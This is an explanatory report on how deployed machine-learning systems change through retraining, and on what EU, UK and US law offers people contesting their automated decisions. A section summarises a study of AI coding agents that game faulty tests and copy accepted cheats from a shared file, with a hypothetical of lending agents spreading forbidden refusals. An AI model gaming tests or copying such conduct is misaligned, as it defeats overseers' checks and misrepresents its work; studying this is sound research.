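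People change their minds too, and doctors don't always know why the guidelines they follow have changed. Hatherley accepts that this causes problems. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. But one can ask a person why her advice has changed, and she usually affects far fewer people than a widely used model does.

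Ordinary explanation programs don't help much because they describe only the current version. Hatherley considers explanations that compare two versions on actual cases, but he expects them to be approximations that could make users overconfident. Developers could also send users a summary of each update. A reviewer might learn from it that accuracy had risen by two points, but not why this man's score had risen.

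Another remedy is to limit how many correct decisions an update may turn into mistakes. Bansal's compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the March version gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right, and the May version gets 850 right, including 760 of the original 800, the compatibility score is 760/800, or 0.95. The May version is more accurate overall, but it makes 40 mistakes that the March version didn't. Demanding a higher score usually means accepting a smaller gain in accuracy. A lender can calculate the score only for people whose correct result it knows, which leaves out most of those it refused.

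For credit, the simplest remedy may be a model that people can read. If the lender adds up points for a dozen features, anyone can compare the March and May tables and see that the deduction for a new business fell from eight points to three. Hatherley also leans towards interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, since they often seem to perform as well as opaque ones.

### Copies that drift apart

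Two copies of a system can also give different answers to the same case on the same day. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, discuss medical systems that keep learning in hospitals. They call change over time diachronic evolution, and differences between copies at different sites synchronic variation. Their article is a tutorial on the ethical problems and doesn't measure the size of either effect.

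If each hospital's copy of a system learns from its own patients, the copies will gradually diverge, and the same data will produce different results in different places. This can be an advantage, because a copy can adjust to a local population that the original training data hardly covered. But one copy may stop improving while the others get better, or develop a bias of its own. Hatherley and Sparrow mention a system that learned to class pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because of a misleading pattern in its data. In a system that learns after release, such an error could appear at one hospital long after testing ended. New learning can also overwrite old learning, causing performance to collapse suddenly.

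Hospitals can sometimes prevent the divergence through federated learning, in which the copies share what they learn while patient data stays at each site. All patients then get the same model, but it may suit the largest group best and serve some local groups worse than a locally adapted copy would. Hatherley and Sparrow regard the choice between a shared model and local ones as political as well as technical, and they are right that no software setting avoids it.

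In lending, the repair-shop owner might score 0.58 at one branch and 0.63 at another. The difference would be defensible if new shops fail more often in the first town. If it comes from a few dozen loans that happened to go badly there, he has a reasonable complaint that the lender treats similar cases differently. To investigate, the reviewer has to know which copy scored him and when.

### Refusals that confirm themselves

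Refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so *D*ₜ contains no record of wrongful refusals, and the next version can't learn from them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only applicants the lender accepts get a label of "repaid" or "defaulted".

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose initial training data contained no examples of repayment by members of a group that made up 15% of the population. The model rejected everyone in the group through every round of retraining. The lender's own performance figures did not reveal the problem. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the data the lender had collected, its AUC was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a lender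 that had started with representative data. On the whole population, its AUC was 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other lender. In another simulation, a single change to the approval criteria in the first period permanently excluded the group.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme mathematical example. Every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender sees repayments only from those it accepts. Nine applicants in ten have a feature with the value −1, and the rest have +1. The model multiplies the feature by a number θ, which cannot be negative, and accepts anyone whose result is zero or more. If θ is above zero, the model accepts only the applicants with +1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ up to its maximum, and the lender keeps refusing nine good borrowers out of ten. If the lender could see everyone's repayments,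 it would set θ to zero and accept them all. The example is contrived, but it shows that missing data alone can cause this harm, because no one in it changes their behaviour in response to the model.

A successful appeal supplies some of those data. Suppose a lender judges applicants with new businesses by the share of earlier borrowers with new businesses who repaid. It has lent to ten, five of whom repaid, so it estimates their chance of repaying at 0.50 and refuses all later applicants in the group. In fact 80% of the group would repay, and the first ten were an unlucky sample. Without appeals, the estimate stays at 0.50 indefinitely. If ten refused applicants win appeals and eight of them repay, the lender has 13 repayments from 20 loans. Its estimate rises to 0.65, which is high enough for it to start approving the group.

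People who win appeals may be better risks than the rest of their group, so the new estimate could be too high. But the lender tends to correct an estimate that is too high, because it makes more loans and sees the defaults, while an estimate that is too low prevents the loans that would reveal the error. Appeals have this benefit only if the lender adds the reversed decisions to the training data. If it leaves them out as exceptions, each applicant has to win the same argument again.

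Lenders can also fill the gap with "reject inference", which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes it as popular in credit lending, but it helps only if the estimates are good. A more reliable method is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that one lending platform approved every application for three weeks, although it normally approved about 37% of first applications. Lending this way is expensive, and Chien and colleagues warn that people who get loans at random and then default may be harmed. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume the worst about refused applicants within a plausible range. In their lending simulation, the results came close to those of retraining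 with everybody's repayments.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing a credit model on approved applicants gives a false picture of its accuracy for applicants in general. Because this problem is now well known, a lender that runs only such tests can hardly claim that it had no way of knowing about its wrongful refusals.

### Predictions that change the outcome

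A prediction can also change what people do. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. If a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it charges her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. If she does default, the bank then retrains its model on a default that it helped to cause.

Suppose, to simplify, that a borrower's chance of repaying is 0.35 plus half the chance the model predicts, because a higher prediction brings a lower interest rate. The model first predicts 0.50. Borrowers then repay at a rate of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so the developer refits the model to predict 0.60. After that refit they repay at 0.65, after the next at 0.675, and the rate approaches 0.70. At 0.70 the prediction matches the outcome, so retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

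They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if people don't react too strongly to changes in it. Let ε measure how strongly the data react to a change in the parameters, γ the curvature of the model's error measure as the parameters change, and β how quickly the slope of that measure changes with the data. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, the distance halves each round.

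*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) deals with stronger reactions. Its example is a video platform, where people watch a video partly because it is good and partly because the platform predicted they would and displayed it prominently. If watch time equals quality plus three times the prediction, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty weight of 6, each new prediction is quality plus three times the old prediction, all divided by seven, and the predictions settle at a quarter of each video's quality. They are too small, but they rank the videos correctly. Hardt also shows how to calculate the full-sized signal from three successive versions, provided that nothing else changes between versions.

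This is reassuring for a platform that only needs a ranking. It is less reassuring for a lender, which compares each score with a fixed threshold and so needs the scores themselves to be accurate. The ranking can also be wrong if some people react more strongly than others, as poorer borrowers might to a higher interest rate. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, which is not true if a lender refuses a whole group.

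A stable model may still be a bad one. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data collected under such a model never contradict it. In the loan example, the bank predicts 0.70 and 70% of borrowers repay. This match doesn't show that the bank judged them correctly, because 80% would have repaid if it had treated them as if their chance were 0.90. An applicant who complains about a high interest rate can therefore accept that the bank's predictions come true and still argue that its rates help make them come true.

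### Advice that expires

The lender might have told the man in March to save another 2,000 and apply again in the autumn, instead of reversing its refusal. He may do that and still be refused. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) tested how long such advice works. The study added artificial trends, such as incomes that rise and fall with the job market, to datasets on loans, incomes and reoffending. Several programs then calculated what refused people should change. The classifier stayed the same throughout, so advice could fail only because people's circumstances had changed.

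On the loan data, one standard method's advice worked for 86% of people at step 50 of the simulation but for only 7% at step 100. Advice from the best of the methods that ignored time worked for 39% at step 100. Another method forecast each person's future circumstances and searched for a change that would work even in the worst forecast. Its advice worked for 72%, though its results varied widely between runs. Its advice was to raise income, which was subject to the trend, while the other methods left income out. On the reoffending data, however, the forecasting method underestimated the trend, and its advice worked for 78% of people, compared with 87% for the best of the simpler methods.

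Nobody knows how quickly advice expires in practice, because the trends were simulated and banks rarely publish records of people who reapply. Retraining would presumably make it expire sooner. De Toni and colleagues point out that replacing failed advice is a poor solution, because the new advice also takes time to follow. The lender could instead honour its advice until a stated date, as it would a price quotation. It would then bear the risk of its own updates, which it can control much better than the applicant can.

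### Change without a new model

Stored experience alone can drastically change a system's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks). One of the visible tests in each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to use special tricks to pass the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

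When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's parameters and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups.

Small changes to the text had large effects. One sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. When the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Conversation history also mattered. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with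 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Most of these results come from one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could have copied a cheat.

Imagine that a lender uses such agents and lets them read one another's recent cases. One agent refuses an applicant because of his neighbourhood, which the rules forbid, and an automatic check approves the decision. If the other agents copied it, the lender's refusals could change within a day while the model's version number stayed the same. Vaid tested only programming, so it is unknown whether forbidden reasons for refusing a loan would spread as easily. But the experiments show that the model's name is not enough to identify what produced a decision. The lender would also have to keep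 the shared file, the instructions and the conversation as they were when the decision was made.

Vaid fixed the model and settings in configuration files and recorded a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of every chat message. A hash can confirm that a saved message is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a lost message from it, so a lender would also have to save the messages.

The lender couldn't reasonably blame all this on the developer, because the lender would have set up the shared file and chosen the check that marked bad cases as accepted. Testing a single agent would not have been enough either, since an agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team.

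### Who becomes responsible as the system changes

In the update rule, the developer usually chooses *U*, the operator decides which data go into *D*ₜ, and users or customers supply those data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a useful case for judging how much responsibility each party has, because many people blamed the users.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to imitate a good-natured young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, within hours the account was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and then it began producing its own. A Microsoft spokesperson attributed this to "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's abilities. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised the next day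 and said the tweets did not represent "how we designed Tay".

The users who set out to corrupt Tay intended the result, so they deserve blame. When Tay merely repeated their words, it hardly had to learn anything. But their guilt doesn't reduce Microsoft's responsibility. As both developer and operator, Microsoft decided to let what strangers wrote shape what Tay posted, and it released Tay where anybody could write to it. Perhaps nobody there could have predicted a particular tweet, which is the excuse Matthias would offer for a machine that learns in use. But Microsoft could surely have foreseen that some people on Twitter would try to make a chatbot post vile things. Lee's remark about the design is true only if one ignores the part that let Tay learn from users.

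Borrowers whose repayments train a credit model are at the other extreme, and on Kiener's account they owe refused applicants nothing. Other people fall between these borrowers and Tay's abusers because they shape a system on purpose, but for a decent reason. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research on groups who coordinate the data they supply, for example to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms or to get neglected musicians more exposure. Hatherley and Sparrow expect some doctors to deliberately influence a learning system through what they choose to enter, much as people try to manage their Netflix recommendations. A doctor who does this may also change the results for her colleagues' patients, and she should be ready to explain to them why she did it.

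The developer remains responsible for what the update procedure permits, including how much one update can change a score. The operator's responsibility tends to grow with every update it knows about and allows. If the developer remotely changes a lender's model without telling the lender, the developer keeps most of the responsibility for the change, at least until the lender sees the effects or should have asked whether the model had changed.

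The lender in the example knew about the May update. Before putting the new version into service, its staff could have run it on the people they had refused in March. They would have found the repair-shop owner's 0.63 and could have written to him in May instead of waiting for his appeal.

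## What the law requires: rights to challenge and rules for changing systems

The lender could have written to the repair-shop owner in May and kept the March version so that a reviewer could run it in June, but probably no law clearly required it to do either. Some laws give people rights against automated decisions, and others control how developers may change a system after release, but legislators wrote them for different problems. Most of the rules discussed here are the EU's. In 2026, legislators postponed some of them and were still negotiating others.

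### Article 22 and the right to contest

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented.

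A bank will usually rely on the contract or on consent. It must then offer the applicant at least human intervention, a chance to state her point of view and a way to contest the decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the human reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision. Under Article 12, the bank normally has a month to respond to the applicant's request and can extend this by two months in complicated cases.

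Article 22 doesn't specify how a challenge proceeds or what evidence should win it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) uses a distinction drawn by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban. A contestation rule sets out details in advance, such as deadlines and how to complain, while a contestation standard declares a right and leaves the procedure to whoever has to apply it. Article 22 is much closer to a standard. The parcel driver's bank can therefore choose whether its reviewers check that it applied its 95% threshold to the right facts or consider whether she will actually repay. The paper also argues that the operator should have to prove a decision fair, which would help her considerably, but Article 22 doesn't contain such a rule.

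Because the bank counted the courier company twice, she can use a simpler right, the Article 16 right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Her file would then list three employers, though the correction would not by itself reverse the refusal.

The EU's revised consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, is more specific about loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, the consumer can demand a clear explanation and a review of both the assessment and the decision. But it protects only people who borrow for private purposes. The driver wants a van for work and the other applicant wants to open a repair shop, so both probably have to rely on the GDPR.

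### Two rulings on credit scores

A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it a score for her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

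The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency could explain it but would have no duty to.

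If the developer runs the credit model on its own computers and sends the bank a score, the developer may owe the parcel driver the Article 22 safeguards, even though it has never dealt with her. The bank can't easily avoid the article by having an employee pass on whatever the score implies. But national courts have to judge how strongly a lender relies on a score, and if a loan officer often overrules it, the decision may fall outside Article 22.

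In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

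They derived this right partly from the right to contest, since people can't properly challenge a decision whose reasons they don't understand. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in the explanation. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure in such cases.

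The explanation the Court suggested is close to a counterfactual. It would help the driver find the error in her file, but it would help much less if the error were in the model instead.

### Explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on developers ("providers") and operators ("deployers") according to how risky a use is. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and education. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person can demand an explanation from the operator if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

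The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, therefore expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR. It should still be useful when a loan officer uses a score to make the final decision, because Article 86, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants the explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 doesn't include a right to contest a decision, so someone who learns from the explanation that a loan officer misread the score needs another legal basis for a complaint.

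The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect six days before that date postponed the duties on Annex III systems to December 2027, a delay of 16 months according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the postponed uses. According to the amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

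The Commission's updated text of the Act shows no change to Article 86, so the right to an explanation probably applies already. But a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the postponed rules begin, and no court seems to have settled the question.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed to amend the GDPR, including Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents national governments, then seems to have resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's early compromise text because it apparently dropped the change to the article's structure.

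A later compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again starts from a right not to be subject to such decisions, and it keeps the rights to obtain human intervention, state one's view and contest the decision. Under the law's present wording, a loan applicant might argue that automation is never "necessary" for the contract because a person could have read the file. The draft preamble settles this in companies' favour by stating that they may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

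The proposed limits on access to data may matter more. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who use their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A bank might have used this to refuse an applicant who wanted her file only to prepare an appeal. The May draft instead requires the company to show that the requester had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, gives the example of Uber drivers who used access requests to defend workers' rights. Turki also reports a trade union institute's finding that the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

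The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can start only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position. For now, Article 22 and the right of access apply in their original form.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. Companies may now generally let a computer make significant decisions alone, even if none of the three exceptions applies. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

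In return, a company must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. That should include decisions where an employee only reads out the score, which the SCHUFA ruling might also cover in the EU.

For the parcel driver, EU and British law differ less than the debate about them suggests. An EU bank can usually rely on the contract exception, and it then owes her much the same safeguards as a British bank. The difference is larger when a company has neither a contract with the person nor her consent. In the EU, the company would need a law that authorises the decision, while in Britain it would mostly need to provide the safeguards.

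### Planned changes to medical devices

Rules on changing systems developed furthest in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices before their makers can sell them, and a significant change normally requires a new application. For software that its maker retrains every few months, that could mean an endless series of applications. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance of December 2024, the process works roughly as follows:

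1. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, specifically enough for someone to check it.
2. It writes a protocol for making the changes. This covers how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, and what result counts as a pass.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
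5. When the manufacturer later makes a listed change and the new version passes the tests, it can release that version without a new application.
6. If a version fails the tests, or the change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer can't use the plan to release it.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of a device whose manufacturer used a plan for future modifications. The software shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA later called the device notable partly because of this plan.

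Suppose such a plan allowed the manufacturer to retrain the software on more scans. The protocol might require each new version to do at least as well as the old one on 500 test scans, both overall and for heavy patients, whose hearts are harder to image. A version that did better overall but worse for heavy patients would fail. The manufacturer would have to fix it or keep selling the old one.

Such a plan partly answers Matthias, because the manufacturer has to state which kinds of change it will allow and which results it will not accept, and named people have to carry out the tests. If a version harms patients because the manufacturer skipped a test, the lapse is easy to identify. Blame is harder to assign if the version passed a sensible test and made a mistake that the test didn't cover.

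However, the plan is an arrangement between the manufacturer and the FDA. The guidance recommends telling users about updates, but the users are mostly clinicians. A patient who thinks an update led to a wrong diagnosis doesn't get the right to have the old version run on her data.

### Changes and logs under the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment". The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and a substantially modified system needs a new one.

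For systems that keep learning, Article 43 creates an exception similar to the American plans. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The developer of the bank's credit model could describe a quarterly refit and set limits on how far accuracy may fall. The developer presumably wouldn't have to foresee that one of these refits would lower the scores of parcel drivers.

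The EU procedure only partly resembles the FDA's. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the developer of a credit-scoring system normally carries out the EU assessment itself. An outside authority might therefore not see the planned changes until something has gone wrong.

Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data for later operations. This covers self-confirming refusals, but the article doesn't prescribe a remedy.

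High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. Developers and operators must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks must keep theirs as part of the records that financial law requires. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and it must identify the system's version and how that version relates to earlier ones.

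A log of events might show that version 14 gave the driver 93% on 3 June, which would prevent the bank from explaining the wrong version by mistake. But the log doesn't contain a copy of the model, so if the developer has overwritten version 14, nobody can run her corrected file on it. The Act doesn't expressly require developers to keep every past version in working order, and the duties it does contain won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

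### Who pays when a learning machine injures someone

The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Liability under it is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Suppose that in 2027 a company sells the robot dog from Matthias's example, which learns to gallop and runs into a small child. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Its preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. The directive thus makes manufacturers liable even where Matthias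 thought that nobody could justly hold them responsible.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product left the shop, so the company might reply that the dog walked slowly at that point. But this defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer still has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company. If the dog's maker could have sent out an update limiting its speed after the first complaints, its failure to do so counts against it.

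The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own engineers missed the defect wouldn't be enough. Since researchers have long known that trial-and-error learning finds methods its designers didn't intend, the argument would probably fail here. It might succeed for a kind of failure that was new to everyone, although member states can restrict the defence.

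The child's parents would have trouble proving what the dog had learned. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court can presume a defect. It can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company only has to disclose evidence that it has, so the parents may still be unable to obtain a version that has been overwritten.

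Liability can therefore close the compensation part of the responsibility gap. The family gets money for the child's treatment, and the company has a reason to limit what its next robot can learn. Any gap in blame remains, and the money doesn't provide answerability either, because the company's insurer could settle the claim without telling the parents why the dog had no speed limit.

The directive also covers only death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or to data that people don't use for work. It excludes purely financial loss, so Matthias's stranded executive and the parcel driver would get nothing under it.

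She might claim compensation under the GDPR for the cost of hiring a van, but only if the bank or the developer broke that law and the breach caused her loss. Holding inaccurate data about her or denying her a human review could be a breach, but a lawful refusal that turned out to be mistaken would not. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs such claims.

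### Is anyone entitled to the version that decided?

None of these laws gives a decision subject an express right to have her case run again on the version that decided it.

| Rule | Who can use it | What it offers about the version | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to fully automated decisions | An explanation of what the company actually applied | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
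| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably applies |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | People subject to significant automated decisions | Information about the decision | In force |
| FDA change control plans | Manufacturers and the FDA | Approved limits on future versions | In use |
| AI Act rules on changes and logs | Mainly developers, operators and authorities | Version details and records of events | From December 2027 for credit scoring |
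| Product Liability Directive | People who suffer injury or certain other damage | Relevant evidence that the defendant still has, by court order | For products marketed after 9 December |

The best argument for an implied right comes from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. If a lender has to explain the principles it "actually applied" in March, explaining the May model is not enough. The GDPR also requires companies to show that they comply. A lender that has deleted the March version may therefore be unable to give an explanation it owes. However, the court was not ruling on a model that had changed, and an accurate written summary of the March version might satisfy a court. But if the lender had counted one of the repair-shop owner's debts twice, the summary would not show what score he should have received.

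Lenders can also argue for deletion because the GDPR forbids them to keep personal data longer than necessary. This is a weak reason to delete an applicant's file while he can still challenge the decision, since the same regulation allows keeping data needed for legal claims. It is an even weaker reason to delete the model's parameters, which usually take up little space and often contain no personal data.

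A short provision could connect the two sets of rules. For as long as a person can challenge a decision, the company would have to be able to run her corrected data on the version of the system that made the decision, and give her the result if she demands it. A developer that held the model would have the same duty. Compliance would cost the most for systems that learn after every case or draw on a constantly changing store of documents, but those systems' decisions are also the hardest for a reviewer to reconstruct if the version that made them has not been kept.

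### A record that several companies can check

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a more ambitious record for groups of AI programs, machines and people. Each message carries its sender's digital signature and lists the earlier messages that prompted it. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so nobody can later alter or remove a message undetected.

After a harmful outcome, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached that outcome. It then identifies which of the remaining commands made a difference and reruns the events without them to check that the harm would have become less likely. A command that was necessary by itself gets a responsibility score of 1. If two commands were each sufficient, each gets ½. Unlike the shares in *The Accountability Horizon*, these scores don't have to add up to 1, so Audita avoids the axiom that caused much of the difficulty in that paper.

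Suppose one program reads the parcel driver's documents and wrongly reports four employers, and a second program issues a refusal based on that report. The record would show which program sent the wrong number and which messages it relied on. Neither company could change the record after she complained, and a reviewer could repeat the decision with the correct number.

Repeating a decision exactly still requires a saved copy of the version that made it. If the model runs on another company's servers and its output varies, Audita repeats the run many times and reports how confident one can be in the result.

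Du and Chen tested it on groups of language models that solved school mathematics problems and on simulated incidents based on public records of robot accidents. In the simulated incidents, it correctly identified the responsibility the researchers had built in and assigned none for genuine accidents. They did not test decisions about loans or benefits.

Audita also labels a program or person culpable only if they broke a duty registered beforehand. A credit model that learned a bad pattern without breaking any registered duty would be involved in the refusal but not culpable, which is roughly the case that worried Matthias. Du and Chen offer the findings to inform human and legal judgment, not replace it.

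They write that the AI Act's duty to record events is already in force, but the July amendment postponed it for credit scoring. Their design lets the machine vendor, the algorithm provider, the operator, the insurer and the regulator verify the same record. The person affected isn't on that list, so the parcel driver would still need a legal right to see the record.

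## Whether appeals and human review work in practice

The law may let the parcel driver contest her refusal, but whether that is worth her time depends on how such challenges usually end. Lenders publish little about this. Better records exist for American health insurers' refusals to pay for care and for online platforms' decisions about posts and accounts in the EU. Software is involved in both, but the figures don't separate its decisions from those made by employees.

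### Few people appeal, and many of them win

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans in the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Doctors usually have to ask the insurer for approval before an expensive treatment, and some insurers use AI to review these requests. The health policy research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. So insurers at least partly reversed about 380,000 refusals, and about 3.6 million were never appealed.

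The success rate of appeals varies by insurer and type of care. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. For admission to a skilled nursing facility, the rate was 95% in June 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The rate was 43% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to ASHE, a hospital engineering association.

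A newer analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), gives a reversal rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025. It covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals have become less successful. The rates for two other kinds of insurance were lower, at 47% and 43%. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two. The watchdog has suggested that insurers review an appeal more carefully when they know an outsider may check the result.

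The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission says in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an unofficial tally of the platforms' own reports, puts the rate at 39.1% for the second half of 2025. The rate ranges from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN, but the companies don't all count complaints the same way.

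The share of decisions that users appeal is harder to calculate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million moderation decisions by eight platforms in those six months. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube made 458 million of them, and the tally lists about 38 million complaints for these four, or roughly one for every twelve decisions. This ratio is only a rough guide, because Trujillo and colleagues found faults in every platform's data and some complaints are about posts that a platform left up.

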